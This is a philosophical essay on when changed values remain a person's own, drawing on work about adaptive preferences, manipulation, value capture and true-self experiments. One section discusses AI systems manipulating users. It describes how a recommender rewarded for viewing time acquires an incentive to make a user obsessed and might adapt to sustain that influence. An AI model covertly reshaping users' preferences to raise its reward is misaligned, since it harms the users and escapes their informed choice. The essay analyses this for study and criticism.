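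Callard's account also depends on there being something good to learn to value, because proleptic reasons aim at a good. If there is nothing good in contempt, the version of Daniel who patiently learned to despise foreigners wasn't learning to value anything, and Callard can deny that he was an aspirant. But she then has to judge the content of his new value as well as how he acquired it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

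People often make decisions by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a harmless case. She can't decide whether to work on her paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can reason the same way, because she will love her child and be glad that she had him. Harman still thinks the girl should wait, and few people would disagree.

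The girl's later gladness will be reasonable, unlike that of someone who takes a drug that makes her happy with terrible choices, which Harman considers unreasonable. The young mother may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, but she will still prefer that her son exists, because she loves him. At fourteen she doesn't love him yet, so she lacks the reason that will make her later preference reasonable.

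Harman argues that this kind of reasoning would need a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, when she will be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge what is valuable. A similar principle may be true of beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, since it depends partly on whom a person loves and who she has become.

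Asking how glad someone will be about her choice doesn't help. In a footnote, Harman describes a woman who is barely making ends meet with four children and knows that a fifth would leave them all considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child but only mildly glad if she doesn't, because prudence doesn't stir the passion that love does. This is also a problem for Pettigrew's method, since love could make the changed self's number very high. The OUPblog post similarly notes that becoming a parent may make someone value parenthood so much that this outweighs everything she dislikes about it.

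Harman accepts that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a good reason to think that one should make it, because people are usually glad of a choice because it was the better one. The reasoning goes wrong when the person knows that something else explains the gladness, such as misleading evidence, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with who she would otherwise have been. The last of these is common when values change. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority, but she expects that the army would teach her to respect authority and to value that respect, so she would be glad she had joined. She argues that this isn't a good reason to join, though she admits that the reasoning may look sound.

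Harman's most controversial example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would allow him to hear. If they decide against it, he may well grow up glad that they did, and they may be glad too. Harman thinks their gladness would be entirely reasonable. She also thinks that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing, and that the parents should therefore choose the implant.

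Elizabeth Barnes disagrees about deafness, which she regards as a difference between people and not as a misfortune. She has also criticised the idea that a deaf person who prefers her own life to a hearing one must have talked herself into liking what she can't escape. Her point applies to other changes too. The fact that someone approves of a new life only once she is living it isn't by itself evidence that she is deceiving herself, since the same is true of most parents and emigrants, and of Daniel.

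Barnes's and Harman's views are compatible. A person's later gladness can be sincere, well informed and reasonable without showing that she should have chosen the change, or that someone else was entitled to choose it for her. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) similarly argues that a preference formed by adapting to limited options can be bad for someone from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another.

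### Unasked changes and signed forms

Authentic value change doesn't require advance consent. Suppose a woman who has never wanted children takes in her six-year-old nephew after her sister dies, only because nobody else will. If someone had offered beforehand to make her care more about the boy than about her work, she would have refused. Three years later she does care more about him. The change came from living with him and getting to know him, and she could see it happening. Callard's account doesn't obviously cover her, because she wasn't trying to learn to value anything. Yet it would be very strange to tell her that her love for him isn't her own.

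Endorsing a change in advance isn't sufficient to make it authentic either. Suppose a man signs up for a six-week residential course that promises to change what he cares about. Every graduate he meets is delighted with it. The organisers tell him truthfully that he will get very little sleep, and he agrees to this in writing. He doesn't ask what he will care about by the end, and the organisers haven't decided yet. He comes home devoted to the course's founder, but the same methods would have made him equally devoted to anyone else the organisers had picked.

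Mele's exception for brainwashing that people arrange for themselves is plausible when a man asks a hypnotist to make him enjoy exercise, because he knows which value he will get and already wishes he had it. The man on the course knew only the method, so by signing he could express a preference about how his preferences may be changed, but not a view about the result. If Paul is right, people facing the largest changes are often in the same position, even when nobody is hiding anything from them. A chance to reconsider in the second week, when he knew more about what was happening, would have protected him better if he had slept enough to use it.

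## Does corruption require a manipulator?

The organisers of the residential course told the man truthfully that he would get very little sleep. Many people would still say that the organisers manipulated him, and that this is why his devotion to the founder isn't his own. If that is right, we could define a corrupted value as one that someone produced through manipulation. This definition fits the cases of Elsa's cult and Beth's brainwashers, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some troubling changes of value don't seem to involve a manipulator.

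### What manipulators do

Everyday manipulation is much less dramatic than replacing someone's character overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. All of these differ from rational persuasion and from coercion, which leaves a person with only one reasonable option, but it is hard to say what else they have in common.

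*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This explains why people who find out later feel played. The definition also distinguishes between nudges. Nutrition labels are in plain view and help shoppers think, so they aren't manipulative. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that customers will take it without thinking plausibly does manipulate them, although the benefit may justify it.

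However, people almost always notice a guilt trip, and a teenager who nags his mother for a new phone hides neither his method nor his aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases somebody tried to hide his strategy and failed. They add that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. The first point doesn't fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. The second doesn't hold for influences that people can see but can't correct for. The man on the course knew he was short of sleep, but knowing it didn't make him more alert.

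Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, whether or not the attempt is hidden. He thinks a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to whatever matters most for her choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. A guilt trip is also manipulation, even if the victim sees it coming, because it makes her feel more guilt than she should. The account also applies to Owen's news app, if someone designed it to hold his attention on a few violent foreigners.

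The nagging teenager is a problem for Noggle as well, because a tired mother can buy the phone without having any faulty attitude. In a 2025 revision, Noggle says that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether this explanation will convince people. Even if it does, the mother's values haven't changed, since she still thinks the phone is a waste of money. Such pressure matters for value corruption only if she gives in so often that she comes to approve of giving in.

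Philosophers who hold views like Noggle's also disagree about what standard determines whether an attitude is faulty. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own opinion. If the leaders of Elsa's cult sincerely believe that jazz deserves veneration, they are trying to give her an attitude they think she ought to have, so they don't count as manipulating her into it, even though they use drugs. Noggle could still object to attitudes they induced along the way, such as a fear of leaving that they knew to be groundless. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, but then the verdict on Elsa's love of jazz depends partly on how good jazz is.

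In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by a method that the influencer didn't choose in order to reveal reasons to the target. This definition requires neither secrecy nor a faulty attitude. He borrows the example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win the election. If lies worked better, she would lie. Klenk thinks she is manipulating the voters because she is indifferent to whether they see any reasons. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he had called this indifference "carelessness", but the word made people imagine someone lazy, and many manipulators take great care over their methods.

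Klenk's view is the easiest to apply to Finley. A recommender system's function is to keep people watching, and it selects whatever videos do so, whether or not they give people a reason to watch. Nobody has to intend the result. But the view fails to cover sincere fanatics. If the cult's leaders chose the drugs because they believed that drugs help newcomers hear what is great about jazz, they weren't indifferent to Elsa's reasons, only badly wrong about how to reveal them.

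The politician's voters, meanwhile, may not have been corrupted. They heard sound arguments that they could check, and bad arguments might have left them unmoved. If they came to care more about prison reform, for example, the reasons-responsiveness test would count the new value as theirs. Klenk acknowledges a risk that his definition will cover too many generative AI systems.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case of manipulation. He thinks people call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to compare it to operating a person like a machine, and that this is a matter of degree. He also counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as quietly soothing a nervous guest so that a dinner goes well. If he is right, knowing that an influence counts as manipulation does little to show whether it damaged anyone's values.

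### Manipulation without human intent

AI systems make it more pressing to know whether manipulation requires an intention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look at manipulation that a system's designers never intended. They describe four features that a definition might include:

- **Incentives:** changing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
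- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its actions affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than she would otherwise have been.

An incentive can exist without anyone intending it. Suppose a recommender earns reward for every minute that Finley watches. Finley would watch a mixture of videos for 20 minutes a day. If shown only jazz videos, Finley would watch for 15 minutes a day for two weeks, then become obsessed and watch for 40. Over the first two weeks, the mixture yields 280 minutes of viewing and jazz yields 210. Over 60 days, the mixture yields 1,200 minutes and jazz yields 210 + 46 × 40 = 2,050. If engineers train the system to maximise viewing over 60 days, they give it an incentive to make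 Finley obsessed, even if none of them has thought about obsession. Carroll and colleagues also note that longer horizons give a system more opportunity to manipulate.

Only the second feature involves intent, which they define by how the system behaves. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they don't excuse its designers. One sign of intent would be the system adapting to keep its influence. If Finley grew tired of concert footage and the recommender revived the obsession by switching to interviews with musicians, the switch would look more like planning than chance.

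In their view, the definition would be too broad without intent. A system trying out actions at random might once do something covert and harmful that its training would have rewarded. They think it would be odd to call this manipulation, because the system did it by accident and doesn't do it consistently. That is a good reason to require intent when deciding which systems are manipulative. But if the system happened to try it on Finley, the fact that it was an accident doesn't make Finley's new obsession any more authentic.

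Harm is also difficult to establish because it requires a comparison. Comparing Finley now with Finley a month ago would treat every change as damage, including becoming better informed. Finley could instead be compared with who Finley would have become without the recommender. But "without the recommender" could mean random videos, a rival's app or no videos at all, and each might have produced different tastes. Someone would also have to decide which of those tastes were worse.

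### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require proof that anyone meant to distort a person's behaviour. Article 5, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further conditions hold:

1. The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially.
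2. The techniques do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

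Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that the law protects people's behaviour but overlooks their preferences. They point out that a system might change someone's preferences now and so cause harmful behaviour much later, when nobody is looking for a connection. They were writing about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the adopted prohibition still refers only to behaviour and decisions, not preferences or values.

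The objection is only partly right about the adopted text. If a system changed a woman's values by deception and she later gave away her savings as a result, the prohibition could apply, since it sets no time limit. It would be harder to show that the system had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Someone with thoroughly altered values can be very well informed about how to pursue them. Beth, for example, understands exactly what she is giving up when she works twelve hours a day. If an AI system did to Elsa what the cult did, but without drugs or any other injury, her love of jazz might never lead to a harmful decision.

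Franklin and colleagues would extend the law to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. That would close the gap, but they define a preference as any mental process that brings about liking or disliking, so a passing taste for a song counts as well as a lasting value. A court would also need some way to tell distortion from ordinary change.

### The fox and the grapes

Values can also go wrong without any technique that a law could forbid. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable, who finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that he means an unconscious process that spares a person the discomfort of wanting what she can't have. It works "behind the back" of the person,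 even though no one else is manipulating her.

Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her own desires to fit what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. Suppose two runners ruin their knees. One soon finds himself thinking that running was always dull. The other still thinks running is wonderful, but she knows missing it will make her miserable, so she sets out to learn to love swimming. Both end up wanting something they can have. The first disparages what he has lost, while the second finds more to value in what is left, a difference Elster considers typical. The second runner also knows what she is doing, and she could stop if swimming proved tedious.

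Adaptation also differs from learning. A man might stop running because he tried other sports and learned that he likes them more. Elster suggested that preferences formed by learning tend to last when the options change, whereas adaptive ones tend to reverse. If a surgeon repairs the first runner's knee and running immediately appeals to him again, his low opinion of it depended on his knee and not on what running is like.

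The reasons-responsiveness test gives the same result, because the fox would have stopped wanting any fruit that hung too high, however sweet it was. A desire for grapes is only a passing want, but people can turn against education, independence or friendship for the same reason. Still, not every adjustment to circumstances is sour grapes. If it were, most of the ordinary shifts that Schwartz describes would count as corruption.

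### Women who accept subordination

Feminist philosophers have argued about adaptive preferences for decades, mostly in cases where women accept or endorse norms that subordinate them. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Her values may not have changed, since she never came to think well of the abuse and might have left much earlier if she had believed she could.

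Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student is a clearer case of a changed value. She excels in her studies and has many friends, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has plausibly absorbed the fashion industry's view that her worth depends on her appearance. The industry profits from this, but nobody singled her out, and much of the influence probably came from friends who had absorbed the same view.

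Benson also describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts both him and medicine, so she concludes that she isn't competent to judge anything and loses her sense of her own worth. If her husband were lying, this would be gaslighting, a standard example of manipulation. But he might sincerely believe what his profession has taught him, and the damage to her would be just as great.

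Natalie Stoljar argued in 2000 that tests of how a person reflects can't explain cases like the student's. The student may have thought about the standards of beauty she follows and may defend them confidently. Christman's original test doesn't help, because she has absorbed the norms so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched them develop. Stoljar uses the term "feminist intuition" for the claim that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity aren't autonomous. She concluded that a theory of autonomy can support this intuition only if it restricts what an autonomous person can value.

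Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences as preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up in better ones. Someone can have such preferences and still be autonomous, so Khader thinks the problem with them is usually that they are bad for the person. An aid worker can therefore say that a woman's habit of eating last and least is bad for her without claiming that the habit isn't really hers. Khader's account separates these two complaints, which the word "corruption" combines.

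Other philosophers object that it insults women to call such preferences inauthentic. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They know that seclusion limits their education and makes them depend on men, but they also see benefits in it, including a higher standing than other Muslim women have. Narayan denies that they are "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and it seems arrogant for an outsider to dismiss their reasons when they have described the costs clearly themselves. Marilyn Friedman goes further and argues that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband may be autonomous if her religious view of marriage is what she cares about most deeply. She adds that choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what a person cares about.

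Some philosophers, including Stoljar, reply that it isn't disrespectful in itself to say someone lacks autonomy. This seems right, but incomplete. Telling a man that advertising gave him his love of fast cars may annoy him, but it doesn't deny that he can think. The insult comes from assuming that a value is inauthentic merely because of its content or who holds it, without asking the person about it.

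But asking has limits too. Andrea Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to answer critics, even if they never convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund thinks only the first is autonomous. Critics point out that a person who has fully embraced an oppressive norm is often confident enough to defend it, and the student could indeed explain her beauty treatments at length.

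A better check might be to give people something new to consider. Diana Meyers describes education programmes in communities that practise female genital cutting. One invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but had a different culture. The exercise doesn't tell them what to conclude. A woman who considers the comparison seriously and still supports the practice has at least shown that her view doesn't depend on never having thought of an alternative.

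### When a number replaces a value

The fox adapts because something is out of reach, but people can also lose sight of a value they are free to pursue. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how this happens. A person has, or is developing, a rich value. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mainly about the count.

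Suppose the hospice worker who came to value patience gets a new manager, who publishes how many visits each employee makes per shift. The manager only wants to plan the rota. At first the worker ignores the figures. Then he notices he is near the bottom, begins to hurry, and after two years feels proud of having the highest figure on the ward. Nobody has deceived him, and everyone there knows how the figures work.

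Nguyen mainly objects that people who adopt such a measure let an institution specify their values for them. Institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so their measures leave out whatever is hard to count or differs from case to case. The visit score doesn't show that one patient needed an hour of silence and another wanted to be alone. The hospice worker also can't adjust the score as they learn from experience, as people normally do with their values.

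A person can use a measure without letting it replace his values. Suppose a frightened patient asks the worker to stay, and staying would lower his score. If he sees her fear as a reason to accept the lower score, the number hasn't replaced his concern for patients, even if he sometimes hurries. If he sees only a lost point, it probably has. A simple number can also serve a person's own values. A man who has stopped drinking may count his sober days because he knows he would talk himself out of any subtler goal.

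### The influencer, the person or the surroundings

In most of these troubling changes, with or without a manipulator, the value would have developed in much the same way even if its object had deserved it much less, or in the fox's case much more. The cult would have made Elsa love polka, and the hospice worker would probably have taken pride in whatever figure his manager published. The student is a harder case, because good looks may bring her friends and jobs. Those rewards give her a reason to want to be beautiful, but they don't show that a person's worth depends on her looks.

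Corruption can therefore happen without a manipulator, and manipulation can leave a person's values intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may owe her an apology, but he has helped her act on a value she already held.

The same entry includes a story about nudges that helps show what a manipulator adds. Jones is on a crowded train with a rival for the same job. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, and Jones uses this as cover to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Still, his rival would have been just as late for the interview if the crowd had pushed him out by accident. Similarly, we have to look at the influencer to decide whom to blame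 or what to prohibit, but to decide whether a value is someone's own, we have to look at how she came to hold it and what could have changed her mind.

A person's surroundings matter mainly as evidence. Nobody could tell from Owen's reasoning alone that an app had been choosing his stories, or from the student's that everyone she knew judged people by their looks. But surroundings alone can't show whether a value is someone's own. Marina Oshana holds that a woman under Taliban rule lacks autonomy whatever she thinks of her situation, because other people control her work, her travel and her children's schooling. This describes well how little power she has over her life, but it doesn't show that her love of poetry, or even her faith, isn't her own.

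There is still one reason to pay special attention to manipulators when judging whether a value is someone's own: they can adapt to that person's doubts. Elsa's cult can notice when she has doubts and find a new way to quiet them, which neither the fox's grapes nor an employee's published score can do. The better a manipulator is at this, the fewer reasons could have changed the person's mind.

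## Do judgements of authenticity only track approval?

Arguments for judging a value by how someone came to hold it depend heavily on examples. Philosophers describe what the psychologists did to Sally, expect readers to agree that her new values aren't her own, and reject theories that imply otherwise. They assume that readers are reacting to the manipulation, but readers may instead be reluctant to attribute a killer's values to a woman who had been kind. If people call a change authentic whenever they like the result, their reactions to such cases provide very little evidence about whether the process matters. Experiments on the "true self" lend some support to the suspicion that people judge this way.

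### Good changes and true selves

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 people short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed. Some changes were for the better, some for the worse, and some morally neutral, such as a new preference for cats. Participants chose whether the change came from the person's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others"), or neither. They also rated how true he was now being to himself. Participants credited good changes to the true self more readily than bad ones. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that an experimental difference explains, was 0.39 for the choices and 0.33 for the ratings.

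A second study asked 201 liberals and conservatives about changes that one side or the other would welcome. Each side tended to judge that the changes it favoured reflected the true self, but the effect was weak (effect size 0.04).

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. They also added questions that let participants rate the true self and the surface self separately. The average answers were:

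| Measure | Good change | Neutral change | Bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of "true self", out of 4 | 2.72 | 1.46 | 2.14 |
| How true the person now is to their deepest self (9-point scale) | 6.81 | 5.74 | 5.23 |
| How far the change reflects the true self (0–100) | 68.4 | 45.7 | 54.9 |
| How far the change reflects the surface self (0–100) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 47.6 |

The effects on the two original measures were smaller than before, at 0.20 and 0.22, but still substantial.

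If people used "true self" only to express approval, neutral changes should fall between good and bad ones. They do on the nine-point scale, but on the other two measures people saw more of the true self in a bad change than in a neutral one. This fits earlier work by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who found that people treat morality as essential to who someone is. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) also report that lay ideas of identity emphasise morality as well as memory. People may therefore see becoming crueller as a deeper change than coming to prefer cats, whether or not they approve of it.

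One item went against the general pattern. When a boss changed for the better, 44 per cent of participants chose the true self, compared with 59 per cent when a boss changed for the worse. Participants strongly approved of the improvement, rating it 76 on a scale from −100 to 100, so approval can't explain their choices. Perhaps they suspected that the boss had an ulterior motive. The nine-point ratings for this item still slightly favoured the good change.

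The political effect was 0.35, much larger than in the original study. Lee and Feldman asked whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to change. For changes in a conservative direction, such as an atheist becoming religious, conservatives averaged 6.63 out of 9 and liberals 4.89. For changes in a liberal direction, liberals averaged 6.11 and conservatives 5.57. The second gap is narrower, probably because the liberal changes included becoming generous and ceasing to vandalise abortion clinics, which many conservatives also welcome. It isn't clear why the effect grew, though the rating scale was different and eight years had passed.

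The preference for good changes extends beyond Americans and people who think well of others. According to Lee and Feldman, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people from several cultures consistently tended to see the true self as good, and that misanthropes did too.

However, none of these questions is quite about whether a value is someone's own. The hospice worker learned patience from his work, and he need not have had any deep inner calling to it. Because he learned it from others, the forced choice would push participants towards calling it part of his surface self, even though it could still be his own.

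### Phineas Gage's accident

In 1848 a railway accident drove an iron rod through Phineas Gage's frontal lobe. Afterwards he was so much crueller that some friends and relatives said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often cited him as evidence that a large enough psychological change seems to turn someone into a different person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

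He gave 140 people a story in which Phineas changes after the accident, either from extremely kind to extremely cruel or from extremely cruel to extremely kind. Participants then read the views of two characters. Art thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and a different person has replaced him. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average answer was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.36.

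Tobia then gave another 140 people either Parfit's story of the young Russian socialist or a reversed version, in which the young man opposes socialism, makes his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants, and later wants to give it to them. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version (d = 0.40), although the printed statistics for this study are not entirely consistent. Some of the sympathy readers feel for the wife who keeps her promise may be sympathy for the peasants.

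All four averages fall on Art's side of the midpoint, so participants on the whole didn't conclude that the original person was gone, even when the change was for the worse. Someone can also remain the same person after their values are corrupted.

Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon* illustrates the effect more neatly. Surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with a mental disability, exceptionally intelligent, and one scholar whom Tobia cites describes the new state as Charlie's real identity. When Charlie later loses his intelligence, another scholar calls this loss a "moment of death", although it leaves him much as he was before the operation.

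### Praise in disguise, or a guess about the cause

On a debunking reading of these results, calling a change "authentic" only expresses approval of it. When a conservative says that an atheist's conversion revealed his true self and a liberal denies it, on this reading they are disagreeing about religion, and neither has noticed anything about the atheist that the other missed. Approval may also affect what people say someone values in the first place. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that beliefs about the true self explain why moral judgements affect what people say about someone's values, happiness and weakness of will.

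If the debunking reading is right, intuitions about cases are poor evidence for any process criterion. For example, Mele needs an exception to explain why Sally's kindness seems to be her own after the psychologists restore it, while a debunker can explain it just by saying that people approve of kindness.

Approval may also explain how readers judge Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since most of them want him to stop taking the drug. Suppose a prison guard pities the prisoners he beats, despises himself for his pity and wishes it would go away. His attitudes have the same structure as the addict's, but many readers will think the pity shows who he really is.

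Alternatively, people may infer a bad process from a bad outcome. Lee and Feldman's participants read how someone had changed but not why, and some complained that they couldn't judge without knowing the motive. They may have imagined months of effort if a man had stopped drinking, or a lost job if he had started. Such guesses are often reasonable. The political results also fit this explanation. People who think there are good reasons to believe in God will suppose that a convert noticed them, while those who see none will look for another cause, such as loneliness. On this reading, people do care about process and would change their verdicts if they learned what it was. This would also explain the judgements about the boss, who has obvious reasons to fake kindness.

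But Tobia's Gage study is hard for the inference reading to explain, because participants knew what caused the change. It was an iron spike in both stories, and they still treated the two men differently. They may have imagined that the spike destroyed something in the kind man and removed an obstacle in the cruel one. But that means assuming the cruel man had been kind underneath, which nothing in the story suggested. The effect in Tobia's study was fairly small, while the gap between good and bad changes on Lee and Feldman's nine-point scale had a d of 1.24. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but a smaller effect is what we would expect if knowing the cause removed part of it.

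### One murder, two histories

Sripada did the opposite of Tobia, keeping the outcome the same and changing the process. All 240 participants read about Bill, who sees a woman he hates, thinks carefully about his desires and values, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. In both versions of the story, Dr Z, an expert at indoctrination, wants the woman dead and plans to raise an orphan to kill her. In one version, Dr Z secretly brings Bill up for this purpose. In the other, a different family adopts Bill before Dr Z can begin, and he comes to hate the woman by chance.

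One study used two versions of a story in which a man called Bill murders a woman. Only 36 per cent of participants agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will when another character, Dr Z, had indoctrinated him, compared with 91 per cent when Dr Z played no part. The murder was equally bad in both versions, so disapproval of what Bill wanted can't explain the difference. Murray and Lombrozo also found that people hold manipulated agents less responsible.

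Free will isn't the same as authenticity, but Sripada also asked whether the killing reflected who Bill was deep down, and whether his upbringing had kept him misinformed. These two judgements statistically accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of indoctrination. Sripada concluded that people excuse Bill because they think indoctrination damaged him, for example by making his actions conflict with his real self, not merely because he didn't control where his desires came from.

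In a follow-up with 120 people, he added to the story that the indoctrinated Bill had learned right from wrong, that nobody had lied to him about his victim, and that his core values permitted killing her. Participants now credited Bill with more free will, as the inference reading predicts. But Björnsson points out in *Outsourcing the deep self* that their answers were still closer to those about the original indoctrinated Bill than to those about the Bill whom Dr Z never raised.

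Björnsson also objects to Sripada's questions about the real self, two of which mentioned Dr Z's influence. Participants could have agreed with those two simply because Dr Z caused the murder. He removed the references to Dr Z and reran the study, analysing answers from 301 people. This time, judgements about misinformation and the real self left 43 per cent of the effect unexplained. The data also fitted better when he treated judgements about Bill's real self as results, rather than causes, of judgements about his responsibility and control. People may first decide that Bill isn't fully to blame, and then conclude that the murderer wasn't really him.

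This is a reason to be careful with intuitions about real selves, but it doesn't support the claim that they only track approval. They also depend on how a person came to have a desire. Björnsson's participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the killing was out of keeping with the real Bill. The average was 1.9 when Bill hadn't been indoctrinated and 3.3 when he had. Participants were quite willing to attribute a murderous desire to someone's real self, but less willing when they knew that someone else had planted it.

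### Telling the two readings apart

Experimenters could measure how much of the preference for good changes comes from guesses about their causes by stating the cause and varying the outcome. New participants would read that a greedy man became generous, or that a generous man became greedy, after a year of reading and arguing with friends who disagreed with him. On Lee and Feldman's nine-point scale, good changes scored 1.58 points higher than bad ones. If that gap disappeared, the inference reading would be right about these changes. If it stayed near 1.58, people would be reacting to the value itself. A gap of 0.5 would suggest that about two-thirds of the original difference came from guesses about causes, provided that participants believed what they were told.

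Other participants should read that secret hypnosis caused the change. The most useful case would be politically divisive, such as an atheist hypnotised into religious faith. If conservatives and liberals both denied that the faith was his own, they would agree about the process despite disagreeing about religion, as a process criterion requires. If conservatives still said the faith reflected his true self, the criterion would be of little use in real disputes, however well philosophers defended it.

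Asking people what cause they had imagined would give weaker evidence, because disliking a change could lead them to imagine a bad cause. Sripada and Björnsson's disagreement over Bill shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which judgement came first.

Experimenters could also show each participant the good and bad versions side by side. Participants who then decided that both versions deserved the same verdict would be admitting that approval had misled them. Those who still judged the two differently might believe that a good value really is more fully a person's own. Tobia sees a similar choice about identity. Either it is irrelevant whether a change is for better or worse, and the intuitions are unreliable, or identity is itself partly a moral matter. A survey can't settle which is true, because that depends on the philosophical argument over correct values.

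Philosophers can reduce the problem by choosing better examples. Elsa's harmless love of jazz is one such example, though readers may be reacting to their dislike of the cult. Mele's killer who wakes up with Sally's kindness is a better test, because people like his new values but not how he got them. Mele and Wenzel deny him credit, but they are philosophers who know what depends on the answer, so asking people who don't would be more informative.

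## Must we know which values are correct?

Even if most people agreed with Mele that a killer who wakes up with Sally's kindness deserves no credit for it, many of them would still object to giving him his old values back, because a kind man is better than a murderous one. They would use the process that produced the kindness to judge whose value it is, but its content to decide what to do about it.

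Two more cases separate these judgements. Over five years, Marta comes to believe that compassion is a weakness. She reads widely, argues with friends who disagree, and spends time with people who need help. Nobody pressures her, and she drops several of her early arguments when she finds factual mistakes in them. By the end she is cruel. Hugo is a moneylender who enjoys frightening his debtors. Kidnappers drug him and keep him awake night after night until he can't bear to see anyone suffer. When they release him, he goes home and cancels the debts.

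Under a process criterion, Marta's cruelty is authentic and Hugo's kindness is corrupted, while a content criterion reverses both verdicts. The process verdicts are defensible if we are asking whose values these are, but they look backwards if we are asking who has become worse.

The content criterion works here because hardly anyone defends cruelty. Suppose Marta had instead lost her religious faith, or had come to believe that animals matter as much as people. We would have to decide whether her faith was worth keeping, or how much animals matter, before we could say whether she had been corrupted. A believer and an atheist would give opposite answers about her faith, and the criterion wouldn't help them settle the disagreement.

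People who disagree about ethics can share a criterion that judges only how a value changed, but it ignores whether the new value is good. A criterion that judges the new value itself takes that into account, but they can't apply it together until they agree on which values are good. Requiring both a good process and a good value doesn't help, because they would still disagree about the second requirement.

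### Recognising a bad inquiry

The best argument for process criteria is that people can often recognise a bad investigation without knowing what a good one would have found. If a laboratory throws away every reading its sponsor dislikes, nobody needs to know whether the sponsor's drug works to distrust the results. Similarly, we may be able to recognise a bad way of forming values without knowing which values are right.

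We can tell that some methods of persuasion are unreliable without knowing which values are correct. Suppose a cult can convince 95 per cent of its recruits of anything. One branch teaches 1,000 recruits that loyalty matters more than ambition, and another teaches 1,000 the opposite. Each branch ends up with 950 converts. The two groups can't both be right, so at least half of the 1,900 converts are wrong. A convert who learns how the cult operates can also see that her conviction is no evidence for what she believes, because the same methods would have convinced her of the opposite.

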